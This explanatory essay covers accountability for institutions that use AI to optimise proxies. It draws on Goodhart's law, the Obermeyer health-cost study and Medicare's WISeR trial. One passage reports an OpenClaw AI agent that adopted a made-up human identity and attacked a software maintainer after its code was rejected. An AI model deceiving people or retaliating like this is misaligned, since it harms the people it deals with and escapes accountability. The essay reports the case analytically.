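# Holding institutions accountable when they use AI to optimise and their results cannot be benchmarked

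## What it means for an institution to be answerable

In the study of government, accountability is a relationship in which one party has to answer to another for what it does. The word comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces it to 1085, when William I of England made the landholders of his kingdom give him a count of what they possessed. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead. That expectation extends to institutions that let software make or shape their decisions, such as a benefits office that scores claimants or an insurer that screens claims.

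Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, also supplied the definition that most of the field uses. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Nearly two decades later, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) still start from this definition in *No One to Blame* when they ask who answers for autonomous AI systems. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, shortens it to whether the forum can request information, discuss it with the actor, and sanction the actor.

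### An agency that optimises

Definitions like this are easier to test on a case, such as an invented agency that pays for help at home with washing, meals and medication for older and disabled people. The agency makes 100,000 funding decisions a year. An assessor fills in a questionnaire, an algorithm turns the answers into an amount, and a caseworker signs. Similar real systems include the assessment tool in Australia's aged-care system and Medicare's WISeR programme in the United States, where software helps to screen requests for treatment.

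The law requires the agency to give people enough help to live safely at home. A computer cannot work on that goal directly, so the designers chose something they could measure, the hours of help that earlier assessors granted to people with similar answers. They set the algorithm to come as close to those hours as the budget allows. *Optimisation* means choosing the actions that score highest on a stated goal, which is called the *objective*. The past hours are a *proxy* for need, meaning a measurable quantity used in its place. If earlier assessors gave too few hours to people who live alone, the algorithm will also give them too few.

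An *output* is what the agency does, such as sending letters or granting amounts. An *outcome* is what happens to people as a result, such as whether a woman falls on the stairs or a daughter gives up her job to fill the gap. These outcomes arrive months later, mostly out of the agency's sight, and have causes besides the funding. A *benchmark* is an agreed, measured standard for scoring results. Chess programs have one because the rules settle who won, but nobody has a list of the right amount for each applicant, so the agency has no benchmark.

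In the example, 8,000 of the agency's 100,000 decisions each year are wrongly low, meaning that the law entitles the person to more. The agency does not know this. Its annual figures may correctly show that it made all 100,000 decisions on time and within budget. Someone who gets too little help sees only the amount in their own letter and has nothing to compare it with. A practical test for any arrangement is therefore whether it would bring the 8,000 wrong decisions to light, and whether anybody would then have to do something about them.

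### The parts of the relationship

The actor can be a single official or a whole organisation, and here it is the agency. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody can sue or punish an AI system, so the algorithm cannot be the actor.

The forum is a specific person or body, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. Bovens classifies forums as political, legal, administrative, professional or social, and they ask different questions. A court asks whether a decision was lawful. An auditor may ask whether the agency spent its money well, and a disciplinary tribunal may ask whether the assessor met professional standards. An institution that must answer to all of them at once faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

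The duty to explain may come from a statute, custom, or a promise the institution made to itself. In each case, the institution has to give reasons, and the forum has to be able to press for better ones. A leaflet about an agency's good work informs the public but doesn't make the agency answerable, because the agency chose what to include and nobody could question it.

Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens disagrees, because an institution that risks nothing can hand over its information and do nothing more. In his view a penalty need only be possible, so a forum that rarely punishes anyone can still hold people to account. He says "consequences" rather than "sanctions" partly to include ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints. In many countries they have no formal power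 to punish, but they can be very good at getting people redress. Pressure on an agency is often indirect. For example, an audit office makes recommendations, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency.

If the home-support agency did nothing more than publish its source code, accuracy statistics and a yearly report on its website, nobody in particular would have to read them, and readers could not make the agency reply. The 8,000 would also stay hidden, because the accuracy statistics compare the algorithm with the same past awards it learned from. Bovens treats openness as only a prerequisite of accountability. Internal logs are also not enough by themselves. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that record-keeping supports accountability where the records help somebody give an account to a forum.

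Publication alone can put some pressure on institutions. Dutch and British school inspectors put their reports online, and Bovens saw little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed findings, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. The possibility of an audience seems to have been enough. But publication seems unlikely to help the 8,000, because the published material does not contain the problem.

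A forum without powers fails in another way. A panel of service users might meet the agency's director every quarter. Its members may well suspect the truth, since some of them could be among the 8,000. But if they ask for the files of people who live alone and the director declines, they can do nothing more. An ombudsman might also lack the authority to order new decisions, but the director knows that parliament reads the ombudsman's reports. Anyone who judges an existing arrangement should therefore check whether the forum can prompt a more powerful body to act, directly or indirectly, before dismissing it. Other forums have the power but lack the information. A court that can overturn any decision sees only the cases people bring, and most people with a wrongly low amount do not know they have a case.

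In everyday speech, people use "accountability" loosely. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens 2010) reports a count by the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, who found between 50 and 70 bills with the word in their title in each two-year term of the US Congress from 2001 to 2006. Most of those bills hardly used it again. In this loose sense, accountability is a virtue, close to a sense of responsibility. Accountability as a mechanism depends instead on whether an agency has to answer questions from someone else, such as an audit committee, regardless of how conscientious the agency is.

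Responsibility also has a causal sense. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) uses "responsibility" to mean contributing to an outcome and "accountability" to mean having to answer for it. The engineer who suggested past hours as the proxy contributed to the 8,000 but may never have to answer for that.

Bovens counts accountability as one form of control, which works through explanation and mostly after the fact. A minister who caps an agency's budget controls it without hearing any explanation. Consultation happens beforehand, so it does not count as accountability, although officials who expect hard questions later may well adjust what they do now.

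This scheme has a gap that matters a good deal for the home-support case. An actor and a forum can go through every step without involving the people who have too little help. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) proposes including them as part of a third party, the public, alongside the operators of an algorithmic system and their regulators, with courts often settling disputes over harm. This seems right, because the 8,000 know things about their own lives that neither the agency nor its regulator has on file.

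### What accountability is for

Bovens gives three main reasons for wanting accountability, each with its own test. The first is democratic control. Voters give power to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to agencies, and each body must account for its conduct to whoever gave it power. The second is preventing abuse, which requires forums strong enough to uncover and deter it. The third is learning, because an institution that regularly gets feedback and has to respond to it should get better at its job.

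*Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) turns these into questions for an assessor. For the home-support agency, the democratic question is whether parliament knows how the decisions affect people and whether it wanted those effects. Parliament may have voted for a tight budget, but it never voted for the shortage to fall on these 8,000. The question about abuse is whether any forum can discover that the agency pays less than the law provides, and whether that forum has a credible penalty. The question about learning is whether the agency gets a timely and accurate diagnosis, in a setting safe enough to keep its staff from becoming defensive.

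An accountability arrangement that does well on one test can do badly on another. A caseworker who thinks an amount looks wrong is probably the agency's least expensive way to detect errors. She will stop writing notes about her doubts if the notes can end up in a disciplinary hearing, but her managers can ignore them if they can never affect anyone. Democratic control and the prevention of abuse also conflict when judges strike down a law to protect people from the executive, because the judges are overruling an elected legislature.

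Bovens and colleagues studied eight boards that oversee executive agencies of the Dutch government. On paper the boards served all three purposes, because ministers appointed them, they had to approve major financial decisions, and they gave advice. In practice they met about every two months, became sparring partners for management, and tended to take management's side in quarrels with the ministry. One respondent remarked that the board's advice "usually strengthens what we already do". The arrangement was decent for learning but poor for control. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with people inside the arrangement, so even the learning may look better than it was.

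Setting up different forums for different purposes is probably right for an agency of this size, but it leads to what Bovens and colleagues call overload. Officials spend their days reporting, the criteria contradict one another, and some of the standards are beyond anything a comparable body achieves or invite people to game them. An institution can become steadily better at satisfying its overseers without improving its work.

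### Many hands

So far the actor has been easy to name, but inside an organisation that is often hard. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described a "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

Using an algorithm involves more people and organisations in each decision. In the home-support agency, the legislature promised "enough" help without defining the word, and designers chose the proxy for it. A vendor built the model, very likely with components from other firms. Earlier assessors and hospitals supplied the data, and a caseworker signed the letter. Each can truthfully say that someone else was partly responsible. Suppose that 200 caseworkers each sign 500 decisions a year, of which an average of 40 are wrongly low. None of them is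 likely to see a pattern, because those 40 are scattered among 460 that are not.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) makes the same point about machine learning in general, where several people work on every stage of a project and the number involved has no clear limit once developers use outside toolkits and model designs. Interviews with engineers, summarised in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), suggest that people in such chains accept responsibility for the component they control and may overlook harm elsewhere. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and some risks arise only when the components are combined, so no supplier knew of them. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the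 harm, while still holding the institution that uses the system responsible. Wieringa's 2020 review of the field, as reported in *Computer Says No* (2021), likewise describes a network of actors who answer for different stages of a system's life.

In practice, responsibility tends to fall on the caseworker, because she is the last person to handle the case. An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, described a social worker who had the AI assistant Copilot summarise an assessment and found that the summary had a completely different meaning. Had she not read it, her client might have got the wrong care plan. This is a second-hand account of a single case. The human check worked, but it depended on one person reading carefully, and participants in the same study also described public servants who trust AI output without much reflection.

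Bovens lists four options for whom the forum can call to account: the organisation as a body, whoever is at the top, every member for the whole, or each person for what they contributed. Courts and auditors often call the organisation, because then they don't have to work out who did what. Thompson accepts this as long as they also hold individuals responsible. If only the organisation is responsible, everyone in it is equally to blame or equally excused, and nobody has much reason to act differently next time.

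Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks investigators give up on individuals too early. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it clears one of 200 caseworkers, it clears them all, and nobody is responsible. He also recommends describing the failure narrowly. "Who caused 8,000 wrong decisions?" has no good answer, but "Who approved the tool without trying it on people who live alone?" may have one. The American commission on the attacks of September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame. Thompson quotes the prose that resulted, including "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled", from which a reader cannot tell whose job to redesign.

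The harm is usually larger than anything individuals did, so even a thorough search for those responsible won't account for all of it. Thompson proposes appointing named overseers in advance to watch how the organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, before something goes wrong. If they neglect this, the forum knows whom to call to account. He admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more people. The overseers also need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know an agency best tend to have friends there.

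Nguyen and colleagues doubt that better design is always enough. They argue that in some set-ups nobody could fill the role of actor, however hard everyone tries. In their example, an instance of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, used a made-up human identity and attacked a software maintainer after its code was rejected. Its operator could not be identified. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) is more hopeful about government. It argues that public bodies can fit AI into their existing lines of responsibility, but only if somebody designs the roles and the records, because digital systems do not produce the right records by themselves.

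The hopeful view seems closer to the truth for the home-support agency. A public agency has a director, so a forum always has someone to summon. Even Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability can become possible once the set-up changes. The agency may well have no one who can explain why a particular person got a particular amount, but a designer can fix that.

### The order of the work

The designer has to make decisions in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. The first step is to work out how past hours, as a measure, can drift away from need and whether any benchmark could reveal the drift. The answer determines whether a forum can hold the agency to numbers or has to rely on explanations. The next step is to decide whether to use the algorithm at all, and what to aim it at, while it is still easy to refuse. Once the system runs, the agency has to keep records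 that let outsiders question it, since both appeals and audits depend on them. People need a way to contest decisions about them. Many of the 8,000 will never use it, so qualified reviewers also have to decide a random sample of past cases afresh, and an independent auditor has to examine the agency, including the reviewers. Where a private company runs the system, the forum needs powers over that company. The last step is to settle the consequences and how to repair the harm, starting with the money that the agency owes to people who got too little.

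## Why optimising a measure separates it from what it stands for

The home-support agency uses past hours to guide its decisions because they have tracked need well enough to be useful. Two well-known warnings from the 1970s, one from an economist and one from a psychologist, suggest that this may not last once an agency uses the hours this way. Both people had seen official statistics become unreliable.

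Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 and helped estimate how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue that interest rates alone could control the money supply. In 1971 it dropped its direct limits on bank lending. Banks then competed for deposits by offering much better rates, people held far more money than estimated, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. In 1975 Goodhart wrote, in a half-joking footnote, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when the authorities use it "for control purposes". Most people know *Goodhart's law* in the later wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

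A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, reports that in a comparison of several developed economies, the measure of money each central bank targeted behaved differently from the measures it did not target. This suggests that people were reacting to the targeting.

In a paper from the 1970s, later reprinted, the psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. This is *Campbell's law*. He compared votes and census counts in Chicago. Officials guarded the votes elaborately but hardly guarded the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs and money, and nobody had used the census for anything political until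 shortly before he wrote. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

### Four mechanisms

Both laws describe a result but don't explain how it comes about. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* case, the measure contains some chance error, so selecting extreme scores also selects for that error. Campbell mentions rumours of remedial teaching programmes that admitted only the children with the lowest scores on a first test. Some of those children had just had a bad day and would do better on the second test even if the programme taught them nothing, so the programme would appear to work. No choice of measure avoids this completely, because every inexact measure contains some error.

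In the *extremal* case, the measure tracks the goal within the ordinary range but not outside it. Campbell describes an employment office that judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, and got quick, ineffective interviews. An officer who sees twelve people a day may well help more of them than one who sees six, but at forty a day nobody gets a useful interview. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that weak optimisation may give no sign of the breakdown. The agency can therefore learn little about the full system from a cautious pilot, even one that looks fine.

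The *causal* mechanism operates when the institution's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. This is roughly what happened to the Bank of England, whose estimate described a banking system with lending limits that the Bank then removed. The home-support agency could easily do the same. Past hours contain information about need because an assessor looked at each person and decided how much support to give. Once the algorithm makes that decision, the hours mostly record what it awarded. If the agency retrains the algorithm on those hours, the algorithm will be learning mostly from its own past decisions.

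In the *adversarial* case, other people respond to the measure for reasons of their own. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Campbell reports that the sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and the catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

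*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to these categories, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that the regressional case isn't what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection seems historically right, since chance error occurs without pressure from anyone. But the distinction is still useful in practice, because an agency can estimate chance error and allow for it, while somebody has to investigate a false confession.

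### The arithmetic of selection

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that the home-support agency also runs an intensive scheme for the 1,000 neediest of its 100,000 cases, and fills the places by score. Each score U is the sum of true need V and an error E, so U = V + E. Need and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with an average of zero. The average need among people with a given score u is then

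E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σE²)

where σV² and σE² are the variances of need and error, meaning how widely each is spread. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and on average half of any high score is error.

With both variances set to 1, the top 1% by score have an average score of about 3.77 and an average need of about 1.88. If the agency could see need directly and chose the neediest 1%, their average need would be 2.67. Selecting people by score is therefore much better than a lottery, which would give an average need of zero, but their average need is only about 70% of the maximum possible and half their average score. The agency can correct its expectations by halving every score, but this doesn't change who gets a place because everyone stays in the same order.

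Normally distributed errors are fairly harmless because very large ones almost never occur. Errors that are rare but large can do more damage. Suppose instead that the questionnaire measures need perfectly, except that a typing mistake adds 10 points to 1,000 of the 100,000 scores at random. The variance of the error is still about 1, and the correlation between score and need is still about 0.71. But the top 1,000 scores are now exactly the ones with typing mistakes, and the average need of the people who received them is zero. If the agency had places for the top 10%, their average need would be about 1.6, so being more selective makes the result worse.

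An error has a *heavy tail* when very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what happens as selection by a measure with error gets stricter. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers fades, but extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the average value of the goal among those selected first rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection. It drops because a very high score becomes better evidence of a huge error than of high value.

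A high correlation between a measure and its goal gives less protection than one might expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 can safely be used to select only about the top half of candidates. A correlation of 0.99 is enough to select the top 14%, but selecting the top 1% requires about 0.99995. These are rough limits from a simple model, and selection can be much stricter before it becomes unsafe if the goal is heavy-tailed too. Still, an agency that defends its algorithm by quoting a correlation of 0.9 has left out the most important information, the size and frequency of the largest errors.

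Those calculations assume that error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. When goal and error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, little changes and the goal keeps improving under selection. They also construct a case in which stronger selection drives the goal down to its minimum, because the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. This would happen in home support if the least needy applicants were also the most likely to have wildly inflated scores, perhaps because a relative with time to spare had filled in the form.

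### Effort, budgets and what the objective leaves out

Even an accurate measure can cover only part of the job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone for a job with several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose a caseworker signs decisions and also telephones applicants whose answers look odd. The agency can count the decisions but can't tell a careful call from a careless one. She cares how many hours she works, but not how she divides them. On a flat salary, she is willing to work a normal week and has no reason to skimp on the calls. If the agency starts paying her £5 per decision, she earns more for every hour she moves from calls to decisions, without working any longer, so she stops making the calls. If the calls matter enough, the best bonus is zero, even though the agency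 can count decisions perfectly.

This result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours and on people doing reasonable work without a bonus. If one task makes the other easier, rewarding the first can help both. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does what the employer can measure and can earn a bonus, while a colleague on a salary does the rest. Their argument also applies to organisations, such as hospitals with waiting-time targets and contractors who keep a share of the money they save.

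An algorithm divides limited resources among goals, much as a worker divides a working week. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a system whose objective leaves out some of the things people value. In one of their examples, a platform's overall value is the sum of its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100.

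Suppose that the platform starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality, and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The algorithm's objective contains only revenue and engagement quality, so it moves resources towards them. The total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. The algorithm continues because its score is still rising. By the time revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are at zero and the total is about 14, lower than at the start. The score that the platform's managers see rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to about 14.

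Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective always pushes overall value below any given level, provided something the objective omits can fall far enough. People must want more of each thing, including those the objective omits. Resources must be limited, so that increasing any one thing eventually becomes impossible or not worth the sacrifice. The system must also keep going until it can't raise its score any further.

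Each condition gives the designer something to change. A legal minimum of help with washing and meals limits how far that help can fall if the objective omits it. A system that leaves everything outside its objective untouched does no hidden damage, but it is hard to build when nobody can list all those things. People can also revise the objective regularly to cover whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react between revisions. For the home-support agency, a yearly review would probably be too slow if the algorithm can shift the whole budget in a month.

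### Health cost as a proxy for health need

The best-known real case involves the same kind of substitution that the home-support agency made. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

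The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large teaching hospital. They compared the number of chronic illnesses among patients with the same risk score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But at the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, in part because they had poorer access to it. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

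An auditor who checked the algorithm against its own objective would have found nothing wrong, and a more powerful model would only have predicted the same misleading quantity more precisely. The developer confirmed the pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients. The researchers then worked with the developer to train a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. With this new target, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% lower.

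The data are now more than ten years old, so the figures are weak evidence about any tool in use today, but the case has affected how people regulate and test such tools. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring federally funded health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from decision tools. The remedy also has a limit that matters for home support. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the proxy because the hospital's files also recorded patients' illnesses, which came closer to what everybody meant by need. The home-support agency's files contain no comparable measure, only past awards and answers to a questionnaire.

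### What AI adds

Soviet planners and American police chiefs separated measures from goals without software. AI makes a difference first because a computer can try far more options than a committee can. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that how far a measure separates from its goal depends on how much power goes into optimising the measure.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a small simulation. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have recently seen. The designers test possible settings of the algorithm with a measure that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings, the measure correlates at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The best setting would give the user a satisfaction score of 56,539, but the setting that does best on the designers' measure gives 986. A committee that compared five or ten settings would be much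 less likely to find that setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example is suggestive and doesn't prove that the effect occurs in practice. It does expose a weakness in tests on past data, which can't show how people will change once the system is running.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the results on heavy tails to general-purpose AI, where the training objective is at best a proxy for what the developers want. As the tail of the error gets heavier than the tail of the goal, further optimisation goes from useful to useless and then to harmful. This result is also theoretical. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy-tailed errors are in real applications. Until there are more such studies, nobody can say whether a given public system's errors are heavy-tailed enough to make further optimisation useless or harmful.

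Speed and uniformity are easier to observe. Some of the home-support agency's 200 caseworkers are stricter than others. Across the agency these differences partly cancel out, and someone who applies again may get a more generous caseworker. An algorithm that underestimates the needs of people who live alone does so in every such case from the day of the update, including when someone reapplies. But a uniform error is easier to find with the right comparison and easier to correct. Obermeyer and colleagues only had to change the algorithm's target, whereas retraining hundreds of doctors would have taken years.

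Overseers' own measures are open to the same pressure. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at the American workshop described "symbolic compliance", where an organisation's practices do not match its public claims or audit reports. If a forum rewards good audit reports, an agency may produce better reports without changing how it works.

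### Do better or additional measures solve the problem?

One could reply that all these institutions chose bad measures or relied on too few. Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, but noted that V. F. Ridgeway, who wrote about performance measures in 1956, doubted it. They can both be right, because whether adding indicators helps depends on where their errors come from.

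In the intensive scheme, one score with normal errors gave the chosen 1,000 an average need of 1.88. If four assessors scored every applicant separately, with independent errors of the same size as before, and the agency used the average score, the average need would rise to 2.38, close to the 2.67 that perfect information would give. A second clerk who entered each form again would likewise catch nearly all of the typing mistakes.

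Now suppose half of the error variance is common to all four assessors, because they trained together and overlook the same things. The average need reaches only about 2.09, and no number of assessors would raise it above 2.18. If the error is entirely common to them, extra assessors add cost without raising the average need. Majka and El-Mhamdi think that combining several measures could be a key remedy, but leave how to do it to future work.

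More measures also help with the multitask problem when they cover the neglected task. If the agency could judge the quality of the caseworker's telephone calls, it could pay for both tasks and she would have less reason to drop one. More measures help much less when they all omit the same thing. Soviet planners tried judging factories by the weight, number and monetary value of what they produced. According to Campbell, a nail factory made its largest nails under a weight target and its smallest under a number target. A target that combined weight and number would have prevented the crudest gaming, but it still wouldn't have measured whether anybody needed the nails.

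Each new measure can become a target in turn, so it is worth having some that don't affect budgets or bonuses. Campbell wanted people to study the statistics that seemed to resist distortion, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. The census of his day was reliable in large part because little depended on it. He also noted that in a Texarkana experiment, contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers, and an outside evaluator discovered the cheating.

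Most of the measures the home-support agency can easily get, such as last year's hours, the district average and the hours for similar applicants, come from the same assessors. If those assessors gave too few hours to people who live alone, all three figures will contain that error and agree with one another. A nurse who visits some of these people without knowing how many hours they were awarded would also make mistakes, but different ones.

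## Finding out whether an outcome can be benchmarked

Sending nurses to people's homes costs money, and for some outcomes, even more visits wouldn't show whether the agency had done well. So anyone setting targets for an institution should first list the outcomes it is meant to achieve and ask five questions about each. For the home-support agency, the list might include fewer falls, fewer moves into residential care, less strain on relatives, and people living as they wish.

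*Does anybody observe the outcome?* Hospitals record when a man breaks his hip, but nobody records that he has stopped bathing because he is afraid of slipping. If nobody observes the outcome, a forum has to pay someone to look for it or else judge the agency by how it makes decisions. The forum should also ignore any claim that there have been "no reported problems".

*Does anybody observe the outcome soon enough?* Someone who gets too little help may move into residential care two years later. By then the agency has made another 200,000 decisions and perhaps replaced the algorithm. A forum can still use late results to judge whether an old design was a mistake, but it needs earlier signs to stop a bad design that is still in use.

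*Does anybody observe the outcome for the people the agency refused?* Care workers notice when a client's health declines, but they visit only people who have been granted hours of care. If nobody follows up the others, the agency's success rate covers only the people it helped, and the forum should insist on a follow-up of those the agency turned away.

*Can anyone attribute the outcome to the agency?* Falls also depend on eyesight, loose rugs and medication. Without a fair comparison group, a forum that rewards the agency for a low fall rate is partly rewarding luck. It would do better to ask what the agency did and why.

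*Do people agree that the outcome is good?* An 85-year-old woman may prefer to keep using the stairs despite some risk, while her son wants her bed moved to the living room. More data won't settle their disagreement, so someone with the authority to choose has to decide and then defend the decision.

An outcome that gets five yeses can be benchmarked once people also agree on what score is good enough. At most institutions, only some outcomes will qualify. The agency can easily check whether it paid care providers on time, for instance, so a forum may be tempted to ask about little else.

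### Wilson's four kinds of agency

The political scientist James Q. Wilson described that temptation in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe outputs and whether they can observe outcomes.

| Kind of agency | Outputs visible? | Outcomes visible? | Wilson's example | A use of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection | Postal software that reads addresses |
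| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Screening requests for medical treatment |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war | AI agents that repair software, where few people check each step but users notice whether the program works |
| Coping | No | No | Schools, police patrols | PredPol, which Los Angeles police used until 2020 to predict where crimes would happen |

The home-support agency is procedural because its managers can count every letter but can't see who falls. Wilson thought managers in this position tend to focus on whether staff follow the rules, because they can check that.

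Software can change an agency's place in the table by making its outputs easier to see. Location data can show where police officers patrolled, and a log can show which answers led to a given amount of home support. But nobody can tell from either record whether a patrol prevented a burglary, so a coping agency that buys such a system may only become a procedural one.

The typology is too coarse to use on its own because it classifies whole agencies, and one agency often has outcomes of several kinds. A tax authority knows how much it collects, but it may not know how many honest people stopped claiming a relief because its fraud software frightened them. Wilson was also writing about what managers can see, and an outside forum usually sees less.

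### WISeR, a procedural programme

Medicare is the public health insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people. Traditional Medicare has rarely required *prior authorisation*, where a doctor must get approval before a treatment for Medicare to cover it. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial applies to treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

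One company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI, under the design set out in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal. Doctors may skip the request and treat the patient, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

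CMS has a serious case for doing this. It cites estimates that about a quarter of American health spending is wasteful and points out that unnecessary surgery can injure people. The health research organisation KFF found that the average cost of a skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. CMS also had some evidence about outcomes. When it introduced prior authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance journeys, evaluators found no harmful effect on emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

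The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. For each refusal that stands, CMS takes the average past payment for that treatment in the region and reduces it by the percentage of claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors used to refuse. The company receives a share of the rest. Suppose a company refuses 1,000 treatments costing $2,000 each, and the ordinary contractors used to refuse 3%. The savings are $1.94 million, and a company with a 10% share (an invented figure) earns $194,000. It would have earned nothing for approving all 1,000.

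CMS has several protections against unjustified refusals. A company isn't paid for a refusal, or has to return the payment, if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. CMS also audits whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, reduces payments to companies with poor quality scores, and can expel a company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%. The company in the example would therefore lose at most $19,400 of its $194,000, so CMS has to rely mostly on the threat of expulsion to deter unjustified refusals.

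CMS also considered how to measure whether patients end up better or worse off. It called a separate assessment for each treatment "infeasible", partly because some treatments have no validated quality measure. Instead, it planned to watch broader events, such as whether people who can't get a pain treatment have more surgery or new painkiller prescriptions, and rates of emergency visits and deaths. Refused patients stay in Medicare, so CMS, unlike the home-support agency, can see their later claims. Attributing outcomes to refusals is harder. If wrong refusals sent 70 people to emergency departments in a region with 250,000 such visits a year, nobody would notice the increase in the regional figures.

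### What the overseers asked about

Known enforcement has mostly concerned problems that are easy to observe. According to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), CMS required Virtix Health, the company in Washington, to submit a corrective action plan because it missed the 72-hour limit for decisions. Within three months of the launch, CMS had sent at least four of the six companies requests for information or corrective action plans over delays, technical failures and poor communication, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

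The delays deserved attention. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, and doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. Those accounts come from a feedback form, so they can't establish how common such delays were. EFF also found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate is a good reason to investigate, but it would be correct if most requests were wasteful.

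Democratic critics in Congress also asked about outputs. According to Healthcare Dive, they wanted CMS to publish decision times, approvals, refusals and appeals. These figures would make it easier to question the companies, but would not show whether patients needed the care they were refused. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026) finds the same emphasis in the wider American debate, where nearly all current reforms concern the process of prior authorisation and few people ask whether it is effective.

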